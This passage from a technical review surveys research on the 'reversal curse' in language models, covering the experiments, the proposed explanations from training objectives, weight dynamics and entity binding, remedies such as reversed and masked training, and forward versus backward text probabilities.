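Instructions showed the same pattern. After training on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", Llama-1 models gave the specified answer to more than 80% of the questions held back for testing. When the instructions had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", the models gave the specified answer less than 7% of the time.

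### Beyond fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences differs from ordinary training, so the method itself might have caused the failure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and then gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. For half of the people, the training data also included questions that gave attributes and asked for the name.

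On the other half, the models almost never answered correctly, even when a question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Larger models and datasets of up to five million people gave the same result. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the name, so the question no longer reversed the training order.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined ordinarily pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much adding a given text to the training data would change the probability of a chosen output. The researchers took the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much various sentences influenced the probability of the name.

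Sentences that gave the same information and put the name last had a large influence, however they were worded. The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had much less influence. Deleting the words about the presidency from it did not change its influence, so it seems to have made the name more probable in general without linking it to the office.

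Order also mattered for translation. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin before the English in each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around a model's final weights, so they could miss generalization that develops in a more complicated way during training. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this limitation by training their models in full. The two methods gave the same result despite having different weaknesses.

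A model might also fail because it doesn't know which relations are inverses of each other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text included "A is the father of B" but left out "B is the son of A". At their best, the models were right more than 95% of the time on questions such as "Who is the son of A?", which require knowing that "son" reverses "father" but still mention A before B. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question also reversed the order of the names, even though the models had learned how the relations correspond.

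### The same fact in the prompt

The failure almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then a statement about one of the invented celebrities and a question that reversed it. All four model sizes scored 100%, except for one result of 97% from the smallest model.

Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with learning from the prompt on reversals as well as syllogisms. For reversals, they either put Berglund and colleagues' whole dataset in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on it. They then gave the model a description and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to three wrong ones.

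With the data in the prompt, the model was almost always right. Fine-tuning instead lowered its accuracy from near chance, which was 25%, to close to zero. The fine-tuned model consistently gave higher probabilities to names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description.

Prompting still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin, on a dataset of 100 comparisons between nonsense words. For example, the model was given "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested on whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that nonsense words may interfere with the model's reasoning over long prompts.

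On their larger set of articles about an invented hierarchy of categories, fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals. The model may have inferred these indirectly from other facts in the articles. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" might also have learned that eagles have wings, and so guess that an eagle is a bird. An ideal predictor would use such clues too, but it could infer that an eagle is a bird from "birds include eagles" alone.

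These experiments used only one model, but it clearly departed from the ideal predictor, which would learn to reverse the fact from either place. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure to learn information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. It also finds that retrieving past text into the prompt helps.

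### When the answer options are shown

A model that can't produce a name may still pick it from a list. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models, each with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, on Berglund and colleagues' facts. They asked each question once without answer options and once with four. The table gives the range of scores across the six models. For questions without options, the score is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply.

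| Order in training | Question gives | Model must find | No options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | Name | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Name | Description | 5–11% | 24–28% |

Models that had seen the name first almost never produced it from the description, but they usually picked the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned that the name and the description belong to the same person, and only have trouble recalling facts backwards.

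Bayes' theorem suggests how the list could help:

P(name | description) ∝ P(description | name) × P(name)

Training on name-first sentences teaches the model the first factor on the right, the probability of the description given the name. When given four names as options, a model can compare this probability for each of them without searching through all possible names. When Lin and colleagues prompted the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, they nearly always started from a name. The models' success with options is therefore compatible with Berglund and colleagues' finding that the description alone does not raise the probability of the name.

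For description-first facts, the models could usually produce the name unaided when given the description, yet they did no better than chance when the same name was one of four options. One model wrongly recalled that Xavier Pendleton, one of the options, composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and chose him. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the same tendency to start from names, which fails when a model has learned only to go from descriptions to names. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not help.

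This could not happen to an ideal predictor. A list that includes the right answer rules out every name that isn't on it, so it should make the question easier.

### Real facts and newer models

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in 33% of cases, even with ten attempts. For instance, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked for her son.

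This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people because the researchers couldn't see which orders GPT-4's training data contained. They also kept only the pairs that GPT-4 had answered correctly in one direction, so a model with equally unreliable recall in both directions would also have seemed worse in reverse. The assumption that a description fits only one person is doubtful here too. More than one woman may be called Mary Lee Pfeiffer, so even an ideal predictor would be less sure of the son than of the mother. Training to protect people's privacy may also have made GPT-4 refuse some questions, although Llama-1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

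Allen-Zhu and Li found an even larger difference with *Pride and Prejudice*. When shown a sentence from the novel, GPT-4 gave the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time, but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

Newer models do much better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, a direct question asked for what came later in the source text, and a reverse question asked for what came earlier. They worded each reverse question so that it had only one answer. For example, many films had premiered at the same festival, so a question asking which film premiered there also gave the director's name.

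Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, and they were easier for nine. When GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, the gap between direct and reverse recall shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning helps models retrieve simple facts they otherwise cannot produce.

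These results show that the reversal curse now has only a modest effect on questions about facts in Wikipedia. But a model may have seen a well-known fact in both orders, so the results don't show that models have learned to reverse facts. Berglund and colleagues posted about their paper online, and in the discussion one of them predicted that the curse would matter little in practice for this reason.

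The failure persists when researchers control the order of the facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with a billion parameters on facts in one order. It succeeded on almost none of the reversals, although a change to the training data raised its success rate to 50%. This model is small by current standards, and the tests of the largest recent models did not control the order of the facts.

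### Does the training text give any reason to expect the reverse?

Berglund and colleagues argue that, because people vary the order of their sentences, a large collection of text containing "N is D" is more likely to contain "D is N" than a reversed sentence that pairs a name and a description at random. A predictor that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of "D is N" after training on "N is D". This argument responds to the objection that the models did nothing wrong, since their task is to predict text and, if N always comes before D in the training data, perhaps nothing suggests that anyone will write the reverse.

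The objection also runs together how often people begin with the description and what they write once they have. Suppose only one mention in a thousand begins "The composer of D is". The complete reversed sentence is then rare, but the test supplies the opening and asks what follows:

P(N | opening) = P(opening, N) / P(opening)

The factor of one in a thousand cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so rarity alone cannot justify the models' failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

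A better version of the objection is that the two orders often occur together in a single document. An article might first say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, and later refer to "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". Such documents teach a predictor to reverse facts already in its prompt, which models do well. To learn to carry facts over from one document to another too, it needs separate documents that state the same fact in different orders. But ordinary training data has many of these, and Berglund and colleagues' third set of facts supplied more.

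Another possible explanation is that a model has learned the reversed fact without showing it in its output, since the model predicts what people would write and not what is true. Berglund and colleagues concede that their experiments can't directly test what a model has deduced. But people who write "The composer of D is" usually go on to name the composer, and GPT-3 also named the composer when the fact was in its prompt.

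Models can learn from earlier training which forms they will need to recall later facts in. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model on facts written in five forms, such as "The capital of X is Y" and a version with a colon, and a second model on the same facts written only as statements. Both models then received the same training on new facts, all written as statements. They recalled the new facts about equally well when prompted with statements, but their recall differed sharply on the other forms. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn to expect reversals, although the experiment was not designed to test them.

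In Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the names in the name-first set never came at the end of a sentence. A predictor might therefore suspect that these names always come first, and the fine-tuned Gemini model behaved as if it had drawn that conclusion. But a Bayesian predictor averages over its hypotheses. Suppose that after seeing the opening, it gives only a 10% weight to the hypothesis that both orders report the same fact, and 90% to the hypothesis that they are unrelated. Its probability for N is then

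0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.09

This is still about 90 times the original 0.001, and even a weight of 1% would give a tenfold rise. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 showed no detectable rise. An ideal Bayesian predictor would give the same result only if it were almost certain that the two sentences were unrelated.

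## Why does the reversal fail, and what removes the failure?

Researchers have traced the reversal curse to the training objective, to the way training changes a model's weights, and to the way a network represents people and things. Each explanation predicts which changes to training should help, so attempts to fix the curse also test these explanations.

### What the model has to predict

A left-to-right model that trains on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" practices predicting the title from the name. It never has to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, argue that this is the root of the problem. Their starting point is the product rule, applied to a pair of tokens:

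P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) P(x₁ | x₂)

Training improves the factors in the middle. In a coherent distribution these determine the factors on the right, but a network doesn't calculate one set from the other. The tokens of a five-token sentence can be predicted in 120 orders, and ordinary training uses only one. Kitouni and colleagues define the factorization curse as a model's failure to give the same joint probability when the tokens are predicted in a different order.

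This definition doesn't quite fit an ordinary language model. When a prompt starts with x₂, the model predicts the token after x₂, not the one before it, so the two products are probabilities of different texts. But the underlying claim that a model gets good only at the predictions it is trained to make still applies.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this claim in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They used masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. They also fine-tuned left-to-right models on examples in which each sentence appeared first with some words hidden and then in full. The training data included many facts in both directions, but it included the test facts only as "A is B". The table shows how often the models completed "B is" with A.

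| Facts | Masked model | Left-to-right model with masked copies | Either model, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, training could hide any word except A, so the model never had to work out A from B. In another run, the researchers never hid B during training, then asked the model for B in the original, forward direction. The masked model also scored 0% there, although it had seen B at every training step.

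In these experiments, A had to be a target for the reversal to work, but that wasn't always enough. The masked model did not reliably reverse the symbol facts when training hid only A. It succeeded consistently only when training hid both A and B.

### Which weights a training step changes

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, explain the failure by following the weights during training. In the simplest version, a model stores a score S(x→y) for every pair of tokens, which measures how strongly x favors y as the next token. The softmax turns scores into probabilities:

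P(y | x) = exp S(x→y) / Σ exp S(x→z), summing over all tokens z

Suppose the model trains on the text "A B". A step of gradient descent, with step size η, makes these changes:

- S(A→B) rises by η(1 − P(B | A)).
- S(A→z) falls by ηP(z | A) for every other token z.

No other score changes, because the loss on this text depends only on the scores that start from A. With four tokens, all scores at zero and η = 1, one step raises P(B | A) from 0.25 to 0.48. P(A | B) stays at 0.25 however long training on "A B" continues.

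Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, under some simplifying assumptions. Each training text has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. Some pairs of entities appear in both orders. For a pair that appears in only one order, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in that order but never exceeds 1/M in the other, where M is the vocabulary size. The researchers also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It did no better than a uniform random guess on the missing orders of those 60 pairs.

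The theorem holds however many other pairs the model is trained on in both orders, because the one-layer model can't represent a general rule of reversal. Its prediction depends only on the scores that start from the first entity, and the relation token has no effect. Each entity has its own scores, so training on one pair teaches the model nothing about another. The theorem shows that gradient descent doesn't link the two directions by itself, but real networks use the same weights for many facts, and the theorem doesn't rule out that shared weights could link them.

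### The same person as subject and object

Shared weights can be enough for reversal. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers on facts in which every person or thing was a single symbol with its own learnable vector. The training data included both directions of facts about 2,500 to 100,000 entities, but only one direction for a separate group. The models then had to supply the missing directions.

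Models with 1 to 18 layers achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This score is the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Wang and Sun report the best score from a long training run, which slightly overstates the models' performance, but guessing would score close to zero. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model also had one token per entity but still failed, perhaps because it was trained on far fewer pairs.

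Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with each token shared by ten entities. Ordinary next-token training now produced 0.0% accuracy on reversals at every depth they tried.

Wang and Sun connect this collapse to the binding problem, the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information about one thing. A transformer represents a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write the name. If the two representations don't match, which they call inconsistency, the model doesn't connect a fact about Alice as a subject to Alice as a possible answer.

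They also propose a second obstacle, entanglement: learning about one person disturbs the network's representation of another with a similar name. Let a and b be the vectors for two people, and let α and β be the activations from which the network builds them. If both people come up in the same training step, the vector a changes by

Δa = −η |α|² ∂L/∂a − η (α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss. The first term moves a in the direction that helps with the first person. The second moves it in a direction chosen for the other person, and it disappears only if the activations don't overlap.

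To test for inconsistency, Wang and Sun made a network predict the internal vector of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. The network then used the same representation for reading and predicting, and it learned to reverse many facts. Performance was lower in deeper models and when more entities shared each name token, as expected from entanglement. In deeper models, it dropped to near zero when 20 entities shared a token.

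Widening the network helped only a little. A memory layer that gave each name a nearly separate slot helped much more, but ordinary next-token models with the same layer still failed. Inconsistency was therefore the main obstacle in this setting. The successful design isn't a general remedy, because the researchers had to specify where in the network the entities were represented and rely on each name referring to only one entity.

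### Training on reversed text

If the reversal fails because the model never has to predict A from B, a direct solution is to train it on reversed text too. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text and a reversed copy of it. Reversing the earlier example word by word gives "Melodies Abyssal of composer the is Hawthorne Uriah". Keeping names intact gives "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". A third method splits the text into random chunks and reverses their order.

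The first experiment used artificial facts about entities with names of two, three or five words. The training data contained every fact in one order and half of the facts in the reverse order too. The table shows accuracy on the reversals missing from the training data.

| Training | Two words | Three words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
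| Reversal with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random chunks of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random chunks of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word-by-word reversal puts the name after the description, but it teaches the model to write the name backwards. The longer the name, the less this training helps the model write it forwards.

The method also worked on facts about invented celebrities like those Berglund and colleagues had used. After standard fine-tuning on facts with the name first, a model with 7 billion parameters never produced the name from the description. Adding reversed copies that kept names intact raised its accuracy to 89.7%, and reversing the text in random chunks instead raised it to 99.0%. For facts with the description first, keeping names intact raised accuracy from 4% to 6%, because the descriptions were still backwards in those copies. Using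 random chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 70%.

Results on real facts were weaker. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and asked it to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten attempts per question, it succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal direction. On standard benchmarks, the best reversal method averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for normal training with the same amount of computation and 47.5% for normal training on the same trillion tokens.

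Models trained on reversed copies of biographies of invented people, with names kept intact, recalled 99% of full names when given all six attributes, but 0% when given only the birth date. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the other attributes, so the models had practiced predicting it from all of them together. An ideal predictor could use the birth date alone to narrow the list of candidates.

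### Hiding words at random

Kitouni and colleagues tried to give a model practice in every order at once. One way is to average the log loss over all possible orders of the tokens:

loss = average over orders σ of Σ −log P(x_σ(t) | the tokens before it in σ)

Here σ(t) is the position of the token that comes t-th in the chosen order. An equivalent method is to hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and predict them from the rest. Older masked models such as BERT instead hide a fixed share, about 15%. At that share, training rarely hides all of a long name, so the model can predict the hidden part from the visible part.

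In a test on artificial key-value pairs, left-to-right models always recalled the value from the key and never the key from the value. Adding copies with reversed tokens to the training data made no difference. Masking at a fixed rate gave 21% accuracy in one direction and 22% in the other, while masking at a random rate gave 100% in both. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, random-rate masking recovered 68% of names from the birth date alone, while left-to-right training recovered none. Unlike reversed text, randomly masked biographies give a model practice at predicting the name from many different subsets of attributes.

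A model could also pass such tests with a crude rule that every relation works both ways. Kitouni and colleagues checked for this with chains of three entities, in which following that rule gives the wrong neighbor. Models trained on reversed copies that kept names intact made this mistake 44% of the time, but never when delimiters marked the reversed passages. Models trained with random-rate masking also never made it.

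The gains on real text were small. When Kitouni and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models on Wikipedia passages, random-rate masking raised accuracy on backward questions from 4.3% to 7.9% but lowered it on forward questions from 14% to 11%. Predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder than predicting the next word, and they found that backward accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

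### Why masked diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models apply random-rate masking at the scale of modern language models. They generate text by filling in a row of hidden tokens over several steps. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with three autoregressive models after fine-tuning on facts stated in one direction. On facts about parents and children, the diffusion models answered 44% to 54% of reversed questions correctly, and the autoregressive models answered between 0.5% and 16%. The newest autoregressive model, Qwen-3.5, got at least 99% right in the trained direction and at most 3% in reverse.

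The objective explains only part of this advantage. Masking "A is B" can produce "[hidden] is B", which trains the model to predict A when B comes later. The reversed question has the form "B is [hidden]", with B in front, and the model has never practiced that. The paper's theory accounts for the transfer in a one-layer model, where the support that a visible B gives to A is

support for A = (attention paid to B) × S(B→A)

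Left-to-right training on "A B" never changes the score S(B→A), but masked training raises it whenever A is hidden and B is visible. In most modern transformers, a token's position affects how much attention it gets but not what it contributes, so the same score applies whether B comes before or after the gap. The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, if B attracts attention on one side of the gap, it tends to do so on the other.

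The researchers tested the theory by changing only how the model encodes positions. They trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in which A always came before B, then tested them with B first. Accuracy was 11.5% with an older method that mixes position into each token's contribution, 43.1% with the rotary method that LLaDA and Dream use, and 99.8% with a method that only adds a bias for distance to the attention scores. A one-layer autoregressive model scored 0%. These experiments support the theory well, but they don't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

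In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B", followed by matching questions, and then tried four wordings.

| Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

He and colleagues present this as evidence that diffusion models suffer from the reversal curse too. But the model did worse on "Whose child is A?", which keeps the trained direction, than on "Who is B's child?", which reverses it. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar wording. Their remedy hides whole names at once and adds some reversed facts and examples of inverse relations. It raised the three low scores by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

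### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues kept the autoregressive architecture and objective and changed only the training data, without adding the reversed facts. They randomly paired real first names as 100 married couples, and fine-tuned their billion-parameter model on three kinds of question and answer:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

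Only the first contains information about who is married to whom. The other two, which the researchers call an identity bridge, are trivially true. Adding them raised the success rate on reversed questions, such as "Who is Bob's wife?", to the 50% reported earlier.

Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer in which the scores come from multiplying two weight matrices. Earlier work showed that gradient descent then tends toward the table of scores with the smallest nuclear norm that still separates right answers from wrong ones. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be smaller when the rows are multiples of one another. A simplified example with one couple shows why this helps:

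| Word read | Score for Alice | Score for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | ? | 1 |

The forward fact sets the score at the top right, and the identity sentences set the two diagonal scores. If the missing score is 0, the nuclear norm is about 2.24. If it is 1, the two rows match and the norm is 2, the lowest possible value. Gradient descent therefore favors filling in the reversed link. Without the identity sentences, the simplest table has a 1 at the top right and zeros everywhere else, and the model can't reverse the fact.

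This makes the earlier theorem by Zhu and colleagues look less general. Their analysis treats each score as a separate number, whereas here the scores share weights, so training on some scores can change others. But Ma and colleagues also assume that "wife" and "husband" have exactly opposite vectors, which builds the inverse relation into the model in advance.

The method was fragile in the larger model. The model never learned to reverse when the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." The original sentence can be completed by copying the name already in it, so the model could also learn to copy and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but fell to 10% when they were three tokens long. It also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and ranged from 12% to 55% across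 the settings tested.

The bridge sentences train the model to produce "Alice" after "the wife of" and a phrase that the forward facts connect to Bob. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that A has to be a target, but it shows that the model doesn't need training on predicting A from B's own name.

### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions might store the fact once and use it either way, or store two separate links. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined models that had learned to reverse to see which they do. They recorded the internal activations at the point where a model fills in the missing entity, once for "A is B" and once for "B is A". If the model stores the fact once, these activations should be more alike than those for two unrelated facts.

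Across 20 facts, the reversed version was far from the original in both types of model, and in the masked model it looked much like an unrelated fact. The researchers then tested whether the model reverses facts with a standard internal operation. They subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, did the same for pairs of different facts, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from unrelated facts in left-to-right models trained with masked copies, and in masked models it mostly failed to distinguish them from other facts about the same entity.

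Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. As they acknowledge, a linear classifier can't detect every kind of link. The activations also come from just before the model produces B in one case and A in the other, so they would differ somewhat even if the model stored the fact only once. The two measurements also give conflicting results about which type of model groups facts more strongly by entity.

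The models had learned more than a loose association between two names. When the researchers put B where A had been in training and kept the relation the same, the models never answered A. For example, a model trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" did not claim that glon are more dangerous than femp. Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that this behavior might count as real generalization, regardless of how the model stores the facts.

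The theory of masked diffusion models also suggests separate entries. It describes S(B→A) as a shared score because it applies whether B comes before or after the gap. S(A→B) is a different score, and masked training raises the two in separate steps: S(B→A) when it hides A, and S(A→B) when it hides B.

This is why a correct reversed answer isn't evidence of a single belief. An ideal predictor derives both answers about *Abyssal Melodies* from the weight it gives one hypothesis, so a reliable correction changes both. A model with two entries can give the same correct answers at first, but after training on a correction that puts Hawthorne's name first, it may stop naming the piece when asked about Hawthorne and still name Hawthorne when asked about the piece.

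To test whether both directions of a fact reflect one shared belief, researchers should therefore change the fact in one direction and check the other. Wang and Sun cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues, which found that editing a fact in a language model did not update the reverse direction. That study used ordinary models, and it would be worth repeating on models that have learned to reverse facts.

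### Which causes do the experiments support?

The evidence is strongest for the training objective as the cause of the failure. When Coda-Forno and colleagues removed A as a prediction target, accuracy fell to zero on every dataset where they tried it, and each successful remedy for full-sized language models made A a target in some form. But reversal is still possible with left-to-right prediction, since Wang and Sun's transformers succeeded at it when each entity had a single symbol.

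The training-dynamics account correctly describes what happens when nothing connects the two scores. It is more an explanation of why the objective matters than a separate cause. The identity bridge shows that shared weights can connect the scores.

The effect of name length supports the binding account. Wang and Sun's models went from near-perfect performance to zero when two-token names replaced single symbols, and the identity bridge also worked far better with shorter names. These results are hard to explain by prediction order alone. The more specific claim, that a mismatch between subject and object causes the failure, rests mainly on one set of small experiments.

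Changing the data alone can largely fix the failure. Adding reversed copies fixed it almost completely in artificial tests, and the identity bridge fixed it about half the time without stating the reversed facts. Neither addition contained evidence that the original facts lacked, so missing information did not cause the failure. It is still unknown whether any of this extra data gives a model one record of a fact instead of two, because Coda-Forno and colleagues examined only models trained with masking.

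## Does a text's probability depend on the direction of reading or the split into tokens?

The reversal curse concerns single facts, but reading direction can also affect the probability a model assigns to a whole text. To measure this, researchers train one network to predict each next token and another to predict each previous token, then compare the probabilities they assign to the same document. A perfect predictor would assign a text the same probability in either direction, however the tokenizer split it.

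### Why order makes no difference in theory

Take the text "the cat sat" and predict its words backward, starting from the third. Each conditional probability is a ratio, so their product is

P(sat) × P(cat, sat) / P(sat) × P(the, cat, sat) / P(cat, sat) = P(the, cat, sat)

where "sat" means that the third word is "sat", and so on. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves only the probability of the whole text.

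The same cancellation works for any number of tokens in any order. If σ(1), …, σ(n) lists the positions in the order of prediction, then

P(x_σ(1)) × P(x_σ(2) | x_σ(1)) × … × P(x_σ(n) | all the others) = P(x₁, …, xₙ)

and the right-hand side doesn't contain σ. Perplexity depends only on this probability and the length of the text. It must therefore be the same for every order too, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*.

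Reading order does change how hard each prediction is. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like "3×4=12" and all equally likely. Log loss is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When the text is read forward, each factor has a loss of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, and the product has none because the factors determine it.

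In backward order, the 2 comes first, and 12 of the 81 products end in 2. Four of those products equal 12, and one of the four has 4 as its second factor, so the first factor must be 3.

| Symbol | Forward loss | Backward probability | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 4/12 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 12/81 | 1.91 |
| Total | 4.39 | 1/81 | 4.39 |

For 7×7=49, the backward losses are 3.01 for the 9, 1.39 for the 4 and zero for both factors, which again makes 4.39.

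The equality concerns one text read in two directions, so it doesn't make a sentence as probable as its reversal. The lowest possible loss is the same for a body of text and its reversal. Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that next-token training therefore doesn't favor either direction, and that models may miss the asymmetries of language as a result. Equal losses don't imply that models miss these asymmetries, because a model reaches a low loss on ordinary English only by learning which words tend to follow which. It will then give most reversed sentences a tiny probability.

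### What trained networks do

In 1951 Claude Shannon studied how well people predict the letters of a text, both forward and backward. Predicting backward seemed much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar small difference in neural networks. They trained pairs of transformers with 405 million parameters on web text, one forward and one backward, with the same data and settings. In English, the forward model's loss was 2.88 nats per token and the backward model's was 2.902, which is 0.76% higher. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862, a difference of 2.65%.

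A model's expected loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. The entropy is the same in both directions, so a higher backward loss means that the backward model is further from the true distribution. Over a 250-token English passage, the difference in loss adds up to 5.5 nats, so the forward model typically gives the passage about 245 times the probability that the backward model does. In French, the factor is about 100 million.

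The smallest models hardly differed, and the smallest English one was slightly better backward. The table shows how much higher the backward loss was.

| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The difference also grew as the researchers lengthened the context from 16 to 512 tokens, which suggests that it comes from connections between distant parts of a text. The forward model did better in all eleven languages they tested, including Hebrew and Arabic, which are written from right to left but reach the model in the order people speak them. Four repetitions in Greek with different random starting weights gave a difference of 2.46%, plus or minus 0.18, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

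Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2-style models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, one for each combination of three sizes, three random initializations and three token orders: forward, backward and one fixed scrambling of the 1,024 positions in the context.

Across 9,413 passages kept out of training, forward and backward perplexities had a correlation of 0.995. Passages with high perplexity in one direction therefore tended to have high perplexity in the other, but the probabilities could still differ, since the correlation would be just as high if every backward perplexity were double the forward one. The forward models had lower perplexity on average, and their advantage grew with model size. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two perplexities, it was 0.19 for models with 124 million parameters, 0.42 for 355 million and 0.67 for 774 million.

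The networks did much worse on the scrambled order than on the forward order, by more than two standard deviations at every size. A scrambled text is hard for any predictor at the start, when only a few scattered words are visible. An ideal predictor would recover this loss later, when it fills gaps between words it already knows, but the networks didn't.

Luo and colleagues connect this to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. In both forward and backward models, attention favored the nearest and most distant tokens. In the scrambled models, it was spread more evenly in the early and middle layers. This fits the idea that transformers do best when related words are close together, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the attention patterns would change perplexity.

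### Did the earlier studies compare the same texts?

A fair comparison of forward and backward models requires both to assign a probability to the same tokens. Luo and colleagues argue that several earlier studies did not meet this condition. Some left out the token that marks the beginning of a sequence. Without it, a forward model never predicts the first token and a backward model never predicts the last, so the probabilities they give a text cover different tokens.

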